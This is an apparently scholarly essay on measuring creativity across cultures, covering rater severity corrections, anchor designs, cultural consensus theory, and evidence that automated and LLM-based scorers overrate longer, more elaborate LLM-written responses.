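Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to extend the model. Its standard form assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which is a strong assumption. Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty (2025), in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, analysed three undergraduates' ratings of uses for a box and a rope, and one of the three separated creative from uncreative responses more than twice as sharply as the others. Mignemi and colleagues would add a parameter for such differences. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to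 ratings of hate speech, follows an older Rasch tradition that treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept, and not as a reason to adjust the model. For comparisons between cultures, I lean towards examining the misfit before adding parameters to account for it, because a panel that doesn't fit may be the most interesting result in the study.

### A half-point gap between two panels

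Suppose panel A rates responses from its own country 3.4 on average, and panel B rates responses from its own country 2.9. Country A's responses may be half a point better, panel B may be half a point stricter, or both may contribute to the gap.

Now both panels also rate the same 40 responses, and panel A's average is 3.2 while panel B's is 2.8. The responses are identical, so the difference of 0.4 comes from the panels. Adding 0.4 to panel B's average for its own country gives 3.3, which leaves a gap of only 0.1 between the countries. (The Rasch model does the same thing in log-odds, where a step near the end of the scale can count for more than one in the middle.)

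Even the remaining gap of 0.1 is uncertain. If the difference between the panels varies from response to response with a standard deviation of half a point, then with 40 shared responses the average difference is known only to within about 0.15 either way. The remaining gap could be anything from slightly below zero to a quarter of a point. Halving the margin of error would take 160 shared responses.

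The origin of the shared responses matters as well. Suppose 20 came from each country, and the averages were as follows.

| Shared responses | Panel A | Panel B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from country A | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 from country B | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| All 40 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Panel B is still 0.4 points stricter overall, but nearly all of that strictness falls on country A's work. A rater-by-group term picks up this pattern. The gap between the countries now depends on the panel, with country A ahead by 0.4 in panel A's ratings (3.4 against 3.0) and country B ahead by 0.2 in panel B's (2.9 against 2.7). Publishing only the corrected gap of 0.1 would hide the panels' disagreement about which country did better.

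Correcting for severity doesn't help if two panels rank responses in opposite order. Suppose panel A rates four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and panel B rates the same four 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both panels average 2.5, so neither is stricter and the correction changes nothing. Averaging their ratings then gives every response a 2.5, which matches neither panel's ranking.

Experts and non-experts were about equally severe when they rated the short stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected. The midpoint between the average score for human stories and the average score for LLM stories was 2.96 for experts and 3.05 for non-experts. Correcting for severity would move the scores by less than a tenth of a point, and experts would still prefer the human stories and non-experts the LLM stories.

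An interaction term would detect that reversal because the stories are labeled as human or LLM, but it would miss a reversal that depended on an unlabeled trait. If panel A prefers far-fetched ideas and panel B prefers practical ones, and both countries produced plenty of each, a comparison by country might not reveal the disagreement.

### Linking the panels

In educational testing, shared responses used to link different raters' scores are called anchors. In Sunkavalli's essay data, 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that recalibrating an LLM judge can remove. One change of model version had made a group of students appear to decline by 133 points, and anchors reduced that false decline to almost nothing. They did not remove disagreements about which essays were better. Having each new version rescore the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of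 the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

Anchors also can't make up for too few ratings. In one test with the metaphor data, Primi and colleagues kept all three raters' scores for 20 people, who had written 40 metaphors between them, and only one rater's scores for each of the other 112. The resulting scores correlated at .74 with those from the complete data, with or without the correction. With one rater and two metaphors per person, random error was probably much larger than the differences in severity. Random error would affect a comparison of country averages less, because it mostly cancels out over many people.

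It makes sense to draw anchors from every country in the study and from the full range of quality, and to mix them, unmarked, with the other responses. Raters who know which responses are anchors may rate them more carefully.

Anchors are one kind of planned missing design, in which each rater scores only part of the set and the researchers choose the parts so that all raters overlap. Forthmann and colleagues start by listing every possible combination of raters. With four raters and three ratings per response, there are four trios, so each trio gets 250 of 1,000 responses. Each rater then scores 750 responses and shares 500 with each of the other raters. The researchers can then add or remove a few ratings at random to reach the reliability or budget they want.

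In the simulations, having all four raters score all 1,000 responses cost $80 and produced scores that correlated with the true ones at .83. Collecting three ratings per response, plus a fourth rating for 20% of the responses, cost $62 and reached the target correlation of .80. This saving of about 22.5% becomes more useful with larger sets, and shorter sessions should also tire the raters less.

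That target is fairly modest, since a correlation of .80 with the true scores corresponds to a reliability of only .64. The figures are also averages over 500 simulated studies, with a standard deviation of about .1, so a single study could easily end up nearer .7. Forthmann and colleagues based the simulation on three psychology undergraduates and two objects, and they advise others to rerun it with parameters from their own raters. Reliability also takes more care to calculate when ratings are missing, because the usual formula for the ICC is not straightforward to apply (*How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability*, 2025).

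A study of drawings from two countries could use this design almost unchanged. If two of the four raters come from each country, any three of them will include raters from both, so every response links the two countries. This is harder with written work, because most raters can read only one of the languages.

Bilingual raters are one way to link the two countries' panels, because they can score both sets of responses in the original language. But they are unlikely to be typical of either panel, since many will have studied or lived abroad. They might also be harsher in the language they know better, which would look like a difference between the countries. If only one bilingual rater links the panels, that person's biases shift all of one country's scores. Using several, including native speakers of each language, would be much safer.

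The alternative is to translate the anchors, but then the panels no longer rate the same text. A translator may lose a pun or tidy up a clumsy sentence. In the example above, panel B was 0.7 points stricter than panel A on country A's responses and 0.1 points stricter on its own country's. If each panel read the other country's responses in translation, and translation lowered their ratings by 0.3 points, a 0.4-point difference in severity would produce those figures (0.4 + 0.3 and 0.4 − 0.3). The figures would be the same if translation had no effect but each panel favored its own country's ideas by 0.3 points.

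Taking half the anchors from each country keeps translation from biasing the estimate of severity if it does equal damage in both directions, because the losses cancel. If all 40 had come from country A, the researchers would have put panel B's extra severity at 0.7 and concluded that country B was ahead. To measure the damage, they could translate some of country A's responses into the other language and back, and have different members of panel A rate the two versions. The difference in ratings would reflect the damage from two translations, so it would give a rough upper limit for one.

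### How instructions and scored examples change ratings

Panels can be compared only if they had the same task. Forthmann and colleagues' raters worked from a common set of guidelines, which describe creative responses as tending to be uncommon, remote (far from everyday ideas) and clever. None of these criteria covers whether an idea would work. If a Korean and an American panel both followed the guidelines and agreed, their agreement would be little evidence of whether Koreans give more weight to usefulness.

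Researchers often show raters a few scored responses as examples of what a 1 or a 5 looks like. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such examples in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* They recruited 80 people online with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which is a loose definition of an expert, and kept 72 after quality checks. Each rated about a dozen students' solutions to problems such as how to help people with learning impairments retain information. Before rating, 37 saw three solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5, while the other 35 saw none. Everyone scored originality first, explained the score in a sentence or two, and then rated the solution for uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness.

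Among the experts who had seen examples, originality scores were less closely related to remoteness and uncommonness and more closely related to cleverness. Only the drop for remoteness was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test appears to treat all 936 ratings as independent, although they came from 72 people.

The experts without examples made more comparisons in their explanations. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that these experts had to search their memories for other solutions, which drew their attention to how unusual an idea was. The examples hardly improved accuracy, since the ratings correlated with an earlier engineering panel's scores at .47 with examples and .44 without. So two panels can look equally accurate while emphasizing different qualities.

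With the examples, the ratings of two small LLMs from 2024 correlated more strongly with the earlier panel's, rising from .60 and .67 to .74 and .76. But the LLMs' ratings of originality, cleverness, remoteness and uncommonness also became almost interchangeable, with correlations as high as .99, which looks like an extreme halo effect.

Showing every panel the same scored examples removes an accidental difference between panels, but it also teaches them the standard of whoever scored the examples. If experts in country A did the scoring, panel B learns country A's standard, and a cultural difference that the study set out to measure may shrink or vanish. One solution is to have everyone rate the anchors before they see any examples, and again afterwards. The first ratings show each panel's own standard, and the change between the two rounds shows how much the training moved it.

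Background information can also affect ratings. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, had 1,195 people rate the creativity of products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Ratings of the same product were 0.18 points higher on average when raters saw an added sentence about, for example, its brand or how fashionable it was. Raters should not see a writer's name, school or country unless the study is about how those details affect ratings.

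### Do the raters share one standard or several?

A severity correction makes sense only if the raters are trying to measure the same thing, and cultural consensus theory offers a way to check this. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out the theory for anthropologists, who often don't know the right answers to their own questions. It describes how James Boster walked Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The people who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when he asked again, which suggests that agreement reflects knowledge.

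In the original theory, each person has a competence, which is the probability that they know the locally correct answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess. With a competence of .7 and five possible answers, someone will be right .7 + .3/5, or 76%, of the time. The probability that two such people both know the answer is .49. Otherwise they match by luck one time in five, so they should agree on about 59% of questions. From how often each pair agrees, the researcher can estimate everyone's competence without an answer key. The best estimate of the key then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people.

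This method works only if one answer key applies to everybody. Romney and colleagues point out that real negative correlations between people would mean that they have no common knowledge of the subject. "Competence" is also an awkward word for taste, because a rater with low competence may be careless or may be the only one on the panel who recognises a good idea.

*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) adapts the theory to ratings on a continuous scale and allows for several answer keys. In its model, each rater perceives the consensus of one group with some error, then stretches or squeezes the result and shifts it up or down. The shift resembles severity, and the squeezing resembles centrality. Neither affects the correlation between raters, so a harsh rater isn't mistaken for a member of another culture.

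To find out how many standards the raters are using, the researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of raters across the responses they both rated, then looks for the factors, or underlying rankings, that explain the pattern of correlations. The size of each factor is called its eigenvalue. One large eigenvalue suggests that the raters share one standard, and two large eigenvalues suggest that there are two standards.

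| Correlation between raters on different panels | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | One standard |
| .3 | 8.5 | 2.5 | Two overlapping standards |
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Two unrelated standards |
| −.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | Opposite standards |

The first and last rows have the same eigenvalues because opposite rankings are the same ranking in reverse. A researcher who checks only the eigenvalues would conclude that panels with opposite tastes share a standard. The difference shows in the signs of the raters' weights on the factor, which are positive for one panel and negative for the other.

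*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers a more direct check by measuring how well the estimated answer key and competences predict people's actual answers. If there are several standards, the researcher can estimate a key for each. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) also predicts each group's consensus about things that nobody in the data has rated.

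The method needs a fair number of independent raters. Lyu and colleagues used it on six LLMs, each of which rated the importance of 26 criteria for judging creativity, such as rarity and ease of use, 100 times. The analysis produced six clusters, one for each LLM, and they conclude that each model has its own standard. But most of the LLMs gave nearly identical answers every time, so almost any difference between two of them would have produced separate clusters. The six also had much in common, as all of them rated seven of the eight novelty criteria among the most important. Human panels often have only three raters per country, which is too few to show whether a country has one standard or two.

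It makes sense to test first whether the raters share a standard on the anchors. If they do, the Rasch model can correct for severity. If the test shows two standards, each needs its own set of scores, and someone has to choose one set or report both.

### What to record with each rating

Besides the raters' backgrounds, their individual ratings, the order in which they read the responses and the details of any translation, a dataset should contain:

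- a code for each response, and the exact text or image that the rater saw;
- the date and time of each rating;
- the order in which the rater scored the different criteria, if there were several;
- the full instructions, and any examples with their scores and the people who scored them;
- whether the response was an anchor, and whether each missing rating was planned or the rater skipped it;
- for an LLM judge, the exact version, prompt and settings, and a number for each repeated run.

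None of the checks described above will work on averages alone, because averages can't be used to recover the raters' severity, look for a second standard or train a model that predicts each rater separately. Sunkavalli had this problem with the Brazilian essays, which came with one set of human scores each and no record of who had given them. Sunkavalli could compare the LLM judges with one another in detail but could use the human scores only as a reference point, because there was no way to tell how strict any of the human raters had been.

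## Training the scoring model and applying it to LLM-written work

Most scoring models learn from average ratings because one number per response is simplest to train on. The averaging largely decides whose standard the model will follow. The model then learns whatever features of the text predict the average, and some of them, such as length, may have little to do with creativity. This can go unnoticed when people write all the responses. But LLMs tend to write longer and more polished answers than people do, and several automated scorers overrate these answers.

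### How averaging favours the majority

Suppose 100 people rate one response. Eighty give it a 4 and twenty give it a 2, so the training label is (80 × 4 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 3.6. That is 0.4 away from the majority's score and 1.6 away from the minority's.

Training on the 100 separate ratings would give the same number if training minimises squared error, the usual choice for numerical scores. For a prediction p, the average squared error on this response is 0.8(4 − p)² + 0.2(2 − p)². Its slope, −1.6(4 − p) − 0.4(2 − p), is zero when p is 3.6. Predicting a 4 would match the majority but raise the average squared error from 0.64 to 0.80.

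More data from the same mix of raters does not change this. With 8,000 raters in the majority and 2,000 in the minority, the label is still 3.6, and training on new responses rated by the same mix teaches the model the same weighting of the two groups. In general, if a group makes up a share s of the raters and its average differs from everyone else's by g points, the label differs from that group's average by (1 − s) × g. To reduce that difference from 1.6 to 0.5 points, the minority would have to make up 75% of the raters.

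Unlike a majority vote, an average gives more weight to strong preferences. If eighty raters prefer idea A to idea B by one point and twenty prefer B by four points, the two ideas get the same average. A group whose raters avoid the ends of the scale therefore has less influence on the ranking than its size would suggest.

Other training methods treat the minority differently. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error gives the median, which is 4 here, so the twenty dissenters have no effect. Some scorers write the score as text, and when trained on the separate ratings, their most likely answer is also 4. A model that gives a probability for each possible score could report an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 2, which preserves the disagreement but doesn't show who disagreed.

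### One output, checked against the same raters

A scorer built on a model like RoBERTa turns the response into a vector, multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. This single number doesn't show whether the panel was split or in near agreement. If sixty people had given the response a 4 and forty a 3, the label would also have been 3.6.

The wording around a response can also set the standard for scoring it. CLAUS, the multilingual scorer for alternate uses, was trained on 136,621 rated responses in 12 languages. According to Domanti and colleagues, it receives each response inside a fixed sentence about how "surprising, creative, unexpected, or interesting" the use is. The sentence does not mention whether the use would work.

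Researchers normally set aside some of the rated responses as validation data, which they use to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. The same panels usually rate both the validation and training data, so researchers keep the version that best matches those panels. Open Creativity Scoring presents Ocsai's correlation with human raters as close to the maximum that agreement between raters allows. Even so, a different panel could disagree with both Ocsai and the raters whose scores it was trained on.

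The choice of validation data strongly affected how accurate AGC-Judge appeared. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) introduced this open model for scoring tasks from brainstorming to humour. Its 48,299 training labels came from three LLM judges' scores, statistically corrected for each judge's severity, and LLMs also wrote all the responses. AGC-Judge's scores correlated with the LLM judges' at .94 on responses held back from training and at .83 on three benchmarks not used in training. On 718 short stories from an earlier study, its scores correlated at .80 with an older GPT judge's ratings but at .65 with human ratings. The validation data had measured how well AGC-Judge reproduces other LLMs' scores, which it does better than it predicts human ratings.

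### Length, detail and polish as shortcuts

A scoring model learns to give higher scores for any feature that correlates with high ratings. Longer stories got higher scores in Luchini and colleagues' data, for example, possibly because raters like length itself or because inventive writers write more. We can't tell from the training data which explanation is right, and the model predicts equally well under either as long as length and creativity remain correlated.

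Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains how an essay-scoring program can work for years and then fail on LLM-written essays. Hao directs research at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. ETS's e-rater program scores essays partly on features such as grammar, organisation and word choice. Students who write correct, well-organised prose usually reason well too, so these features are a decent proxy for reasoning. But an LLM can write equally clean prose with a weak argument, and e-rater then scores the essay too high.

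*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared e-rater's scores with human scores on 2,000 essays by ten LLMs from 2023 and 2024. Professional GRE raters, who did not know that AI had written any of the essays, scored them from 0 to 6. E-rater's average score was higher than the human raters' for all ten LLMs, and for nine of them the difference was between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

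The tenth was the original Llama, which often produced poor essays. The human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. The average score was 1.82 from the human raters and 4.04 from e-rater. All these LLMs are now old, and e-rater scores argument rather than creativity, but a creativity scorer that relies on fluent language could fail in the same way.

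A scoring model could also use vocabulary as a shortcut. The non-experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study liked varied wording, so a model trained on their scores could predict those ratings fairly well by counting distinct words.

### Why very good and very bad work gets the wrong score

A fine-tuned scorer makes its largest errors at the ends of the scale, partly because minimizing squared error means predicting closer to the average when the model can't fully distinguish good responses from ordinary ones. If the best predictions correlate with the labels at r, and the relationship is roughly linear, then responses with a label of y receive an average prediction of m + r²(y − m), where m is the average label. With an average label of 2.5 and a correlation of .80, responses that the panel scored 4.5 get about 3.8, and those it scored 1 get about 1.5. If the correlation is only .60, responses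 scored 4.5 get about 3.2.

Scoring models also have few extreme examples to learn from. An average of 5 requires every rater to give a 5, which becomes less likely as the panel grows. In the 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork that Domanti and colleagues studied, 94% of the human scores were 2.0, and only 19 responses scored 4 or higher. A model trained on these scores that always predicted a 2 would seldom be far off, but it would miss the 19 ideas that are most important for a creativity test to find.

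Ocsai gave exactly 3.0 to 60% of the same responses, and CLAUS's scores fell in a narrow band. ChatGPT-4o, which wasn't specially trained for the task, spread its scores along the scale, giving no single value to more than 20% of responses. This wider spread doesn't prove that its scores were more accurate, because the human raters' scores were clustered even more tightly than Ocsai's, around a value one point lower.

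### LLM-written ideas as a new population

When an LLM writes the responses, the original panel's standard can stay the same, but the features that predicted the panel's ratings of human responses may not predict its ratings of LLM responses. In that sense, applying a scoring model trained on human responses to LLM responses is like applying it to people from another country or age group.

Unlike the human raters, all three automated scorers that Domanti and colleagues tested ranked ChatGPT-4o's ideas above the students'. To investigate, the researchers cut every response down to its core idea and ran the scorers again. In the table, the figure for students is the midpoint between the average for the more creative half of the students and the average for the less creative half.

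| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o's full responses | Students' full responses | ChatGPT-4o's core ideas | Students' core ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

ChatGPT-4o lost its lead when Domanti and colleagues compared it with only the more creative half of the students. All three scorers rated these students higher, though for Ocsai the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers divided the students separately for each scorer, using that scorer's own ratings, so "more creative" means the students whom the scorer had rated highest. Ocsai and CLAUS still rated ChatGPT-4o above the less creative half.

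A comparison with all the students seems fairer. In that comparison, CLAUS's preference disappeared and ChatGPT-4o's reversed, but Ocsai's shrank by only about a third, from 0.21 to 0.14 points.

The remaining gap in Ocsai's scores may explain an apparent conflict between two earlier studies that Domanti and colleagues describe. Min Tang and colleagues found that Ocsai overrated ideas that people had produced with ChatGPT's help, and that this advantage shrank considerably when they controlled for character count. Vikram Arora and colleagues scored only the core ideas and found that Ocsai still rated ideas from three LLMs above ideas from people. Both results make sense if elaboration accounts for only part of the gap.

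Cutting responses to their core ideas may also remove some of their originality. One LLM response in Arora and colleagues' study suggested filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and adding a rake made from toothpicks. The shortened version, "Portable Zen Garden", leaves out the rake. People might also find the full version more original, in which case the automated scorers' higher scores for it were partly justified. We can't tell, because the human raters scored only the full responses.

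Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025), in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, gave a version of the alternate uses task to seven LLMs and 30 people, then reworded the LLMs' answers more concisely while keeping the core ideas. Four automated scorers (Ocsai, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools) rated both versions. The LLMs' median lead in originality across comparisons fell from 1.46 standard deviations with the original wording to 0.80 after the rewording.

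So wordiness accounted for a little under half of the lead. The rest could come from better ideas, from traces of LLM style that survived the rewording, or from a preference unrelated to either. We can't determine which from automated scores alone. Thirty people are also a small sample to represent human originality.

### An LLM judge that gave every AI story a 5

A story has room for more detail than a suggested use for a shoe. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, with authorship hidden from both.

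The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. Human raters gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 and the human stories 3.16, a difference that was not statistically significant.

On creativity, the judge was mainly too lenient, scoring both sets of stories about 1.7 points higher than people did. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90, which left a gap of 0.10 between the two sets, about the same as the human raters' gap of 0.11. Its preference for AI writing is much clearer in the novelty ratings, where it put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead and people put them only 0.15 ahead.

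The human ratings are also uncertain. Each story averaged about 2.2 ratings, and the true difference in creativity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, and an LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, had translated the human stories into Italian. Raters who chose the Italian versions were comparing AI prose with an AI translation of human prose, which may have hidden some of the difference.

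Tutone and colleagues also checked which qualities went with a high creativity score. The judge's creativity scores followed elaboration most closely, while people's followed novelty, originality, surprise and value more closely. When rating surprise in the human stories, the judge's scores had practically no relation to people's (a rank correlation of .01). The judge was an older model by 2026, so newer ones might do better.

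### Does the bias favour machines or detail?

Automated scorers might favour machine-written text itself, perhaps because its phrasing resembles what they would produce. Or they might reward detail, and LLM answers tend to be detailed. A scorer that rewards detail will also underrate people who answer briefly, including groups of students whose schools teach them to be concise.

The 718 stories on which Beaty and colleagues tested AGC-Judge offer a useful clue, because two generations of LLM wrote some of them.

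| Stories by | Human raters | Older GPT judge | AGC-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.93 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

The GPT judge rated GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher than human-written ones, although human raters saw no difference. Like the human raters, it rated GPT-3's stories slightly lower than human-written ones, so machine authorship alone cannot explain its preference for GPT-4's. It could still favour text by models similar to itself.

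Labels seem to have the opposite effect. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment by Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals in which 556 people and a panel of LLMs compared pairs of texts written in a given style. Both people and LLMs were biased towards texts labelled as human-written. When an LLM judge prefers unlabelled AI text, the cause is therefore more likely to be something in the text than a bias towards AI authorship itself.

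This complicates one of the fixes that Beaty and colleagues tried. When AGC-Judge scored responses by people and LLMs to five creativity tasks, it gave the LLMs an average of 33.5 on a scale of 10 to 50 and the people 22.1. The researchers then told it about LLM judges' known bias, asked it to concentrate on the idea, and labelled each response as human or AI. The gap fell from 11.4 points to 7.4. Some of that fall may come from a new bias in favour of the "human" label. It is also unclear how large the gap should have been, because the researchers had computed measures of novelty and diversity for these responses but no human ratings. (AGC-Judge's scores in the table come from a prompt that labelled the source too.)

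Beaty and colleagues also tested the effect of writing style directly. They had an LLM rewrite 25 sets of human responses in a polished style and 25 sets of LLM responses in a casual one, while keeping every idea. AGC-Judge's scores rose by 0.40 points for the polished human responses and 0.52 for the casual LLM ones, far less than the gap of 11.4.

Urban and colleagues' rewording cut the wordiness and removed almost half the gap, while Beaty and colleagues changed the tone but kept all the content, presumably including the details. Together, these seemingly conflicting results suggest that the amount of detail matters more than the tone, though the experiments used different scorers and only the first focused on alternate uses.

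On balance, the evidence favours elaboration as the larger cause, at least for CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o, and Ocsai's remaining preference is unexplained. A better test would take ideas from both people and LLMs and write a short and a long version of each, with people doing half of the rewriting. The automated scorers would score all the versions, and so would human raters who didn't know the source, to show how much originality the details add. If a scorer exceeded the human ratings by more on long versions than on short ones, regardless of who had the idea or wrote it up, it would be rewarding detail too much. If it exceeded them by more on LLM-written versions than on human-written ones of equal length, it would be favouring machine text.

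### Separating analysis from judging

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, tried to reduce both leniency and the effect of length by keeping the judge from seeing the response. Their system, CreaEval, scores a six-step task. The writer reads a scenario about the future, such as one on food safety, lists the challenges in it and chooses one problem. The writer then proposes solutions, sets criteria for comparing them, ranks the solutions and develops the best one into a plan.

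One LLM reads the response one step at a time. At each step, it writes notes on each quality to be scored and a short summary that it carries forward to later steps. A second LLM receives only the scenario, the notes and the scoring rules, and assigns all the scores. For example, if the notes describe the chosen problem as "a minor issue", the second LLM might give it a 6 out of 10 for adequacy.

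On 200 responses that two people had scored, CreaEval's average agreement with the human scores was .64, compared with .24 for an LLM that scored the responses directly. The statistic, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A small fine-tuned model reached .47, but its training set had only about 140 responses.

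Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the summaries, agreement fell to .49. When one LLM did the analysis and the scoring together, it fell to .21, slightly worse than direct scoring. Taking notes on all six steps at once reduced it to .01, because the notes for some qualities shrank to just "yes" or "no". So the benefit depends on detailed notes as much as on separating analysis from scoring.

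CreaEval does appear to reduce leniency. When rating the originality of the proposed solutions, the LLM judges that worked without separate notes or training gave mostly scores near the top of the scale, while CreaEval's scores followed the human scores more closely.

The evidence on length is weaker. The correlation between the length of the final plan and its score for development, meaning its level of detail, fell by only 5.81% relative to direct scoring. A longer plan should often score higher on development, so it isn't clear how far the correlation ought to fall. A test on originality would be better evidence of whether the method stops the judge from rewarding length itself.

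The separation is also less complete than it sounds. Calling something "a minor issue" is already a judgement, so the first LLM does some of the scoring, and any preference it has for detail can carry over into the notes. Four judges working from the same notes agreed with the human scores about equally well, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But any bias in the notes would affect all four judges.

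CreaEval took a median of 173 seconds per response, compared with 30 for direct scoring, and used about three times as much text. On the much simpler alternate uses task, its agreement was .74, compared with .27 for direct scoring and .69 for a fine-tuned model. The difference between CreaEval and the fine-tuned model was not statistically significant, so a team that already has a good set of ratings for such a task may gain little from the extra step. Wang and colleagues did not compare human authors with LLM authors, so it is unknown whether the method would reduce the preference for AI-written work.

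## Testing a creativity scorer on another language or population

Developers usually test a scoring model on responses much like those it was trained on, and its scores correlate with human ratings at about .80. On a new task, the correlation can stay about the same or fall by half. In tests of trained scorers across languages, it has ranged from roughly .4 to .9. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a score of 3 means the same in Polish as in Arabic, because correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the scores are overall.

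### Five tests of increasing difficulty

Researchers use words like "unseen" and "generalises" for tests that differ a great deal in difficulty.

| What is new in the test | What the training data still cover |
|---|---|
| The responses | The items, the raters and often the same writers |
| An item | The raters, the language and often the same writers |
| The writers | The items, the raters and the language |
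| A language, with local ratings in training | Other responses in that language, scored by the same raters |
| A language, with no local ratings in training | Perhaps the items, but neither the language nor the raters |

The order is only rough, since an odd item in a familiar language may be harder than a familiar item in a new one.

On the creative problem-solving task, scorers can be much less accurate on new problems than on known ones. Luchini and colleagues trained their scorers on only 2,000 responses, and the correlation with human ratings was about .80 for originality and .83 for quality. On new problems, Laverghetta and colleagues report a correlation of .41 for originality. Squaring the originality correlations gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the scorer accounts for, about 64% for known problems and 17% for new ones.

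For stories, by contrast, the English scorer did almost as well on a new three-word prompt as on familiar ones. This may be because a long, vivid story looks much the same whichever three words it has to include. Whether a solution to a dilemma is unusual depends on what other people suggest for that dilemma, which a scorer can't learn from other dilemmas. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the story result comes from a single new prompt.

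The English test also had few new writers. Its 153 participants each wrote seven stories, and Luchini and colleagues split the stories at random rather than by participant. Most people with stories in the test set therefore had others in the training set, and this was also true for the new prompt. If inventive writers have recognisable habits, those habits could have improved the scorer's results. Splitting the data by participant would remove this problem with no drawback.

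A German scorer for scientific creativity had a similar advantage. In *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German*, Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues asked 1,272 school students, aged about 11 to 18, why a classroom might be 4°C warmer than it was 19 years earlier. One high-scoring answer was that a supernatural person from another dimension had made the sun hotter. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, on 9,400 answers. On another 2,682 answers, its predictions correlated with human ratings at .80.

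The researchers first removed duplicates, which cut 18,314 answers to 13,423. This was sensible because many students give the same obvious answer, and a scorer could simply memorize its rating from the training data. But the students averaged more than 14 answers each, so a random split would again have put the same people in both the training and test data. Both sets also used the same item and the same 40 raters. Under these conditions, a correlation of .80 is good evidence that the scorer can save the raters work on this question, but it tells us little about any other use.

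### Eleven languages and one story prompt

In 2025, Luchini and colleagues published a much broader test, with 1,638 stories in 11 languages. Each participant wrote one five-sentence story in a language they spoke fluently, including the words "pen", "paper" and "write". Members of the research team who spoke the 11 languages had picked this prompt from those in an earlier study as the most linguistically and culturally accessible.

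Each language had 140 to 152 stories. A separate panel of three fluent raters scored each language's stories from 1 to 5, except in French, which had two raters. All panels used the same instructions.

The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa on the stories in their original languages. They divided each language's stories into five parts of about 30, trained the model on four parts from every language plus the 598 English stories from the earlier experiment, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Nobody had written more than one of the 1,638 stories, so every test story came from a writer whose work was not in the training data. They also translated the stories into English with Google Translate and trained the English-only RoBERTa on the translations.

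| Language | Rater reliability (ICC) | Correlation, original stories | Correlation, English translations | Correlation, length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | .84 | .83 | .73 | .48 |
| Chinese | .83 | .72 | .82 | .26 |
| Dutch | .87 | .79 | .80 | .35 |
| English | .80 | .87 | .86 | .63 |
| French | .78 | .83 | .82 | .58 |
| German | .75 | .75 | .75 | .45 |
| Hebrew | .79 | .76 | .75 | .41 |
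| Italian | .87 | .80 | .82 | .37 |
| Polish | .88 | .87 | .85 | .46 |
| Russian | .77 | .77 | .73 | .29 |
| Spanish | .78 | .74 | .75 | .39 |

These figures are impressive for a small model trained on only about 120 stories in most languages. The scorer predicted ratings better than story length did in every language. Longer stories still got higher ratings in all 11 languages, although the instructions asked raters not to focus too much on length.

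The Chinese correlation rose from .72 to .82 when the scorer read translations of the same stories, with the ratings unchanged. This means a program could learn the Chinese raters' standard, and the lower correlation on the original text more likely came from XLM-RoBERTa's handling of Chinese. The Arabic correlation fell from .83 to .73, perhaps because the translations lost something. With about 150 stories per language, each correlation is uncertain by roughly .05 to .10 either way, so I consider these explanations likely but not settled.

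The scorer's top results in English and Polish are harder to explain. English supplied about 700 of the roughly 1,900 training stories, which should have helped. The Polish stories were the most similar to one another, so a Polish test story was probably close to something in the training data. But that explanation doesn't fit English, whose stories were the most varied.

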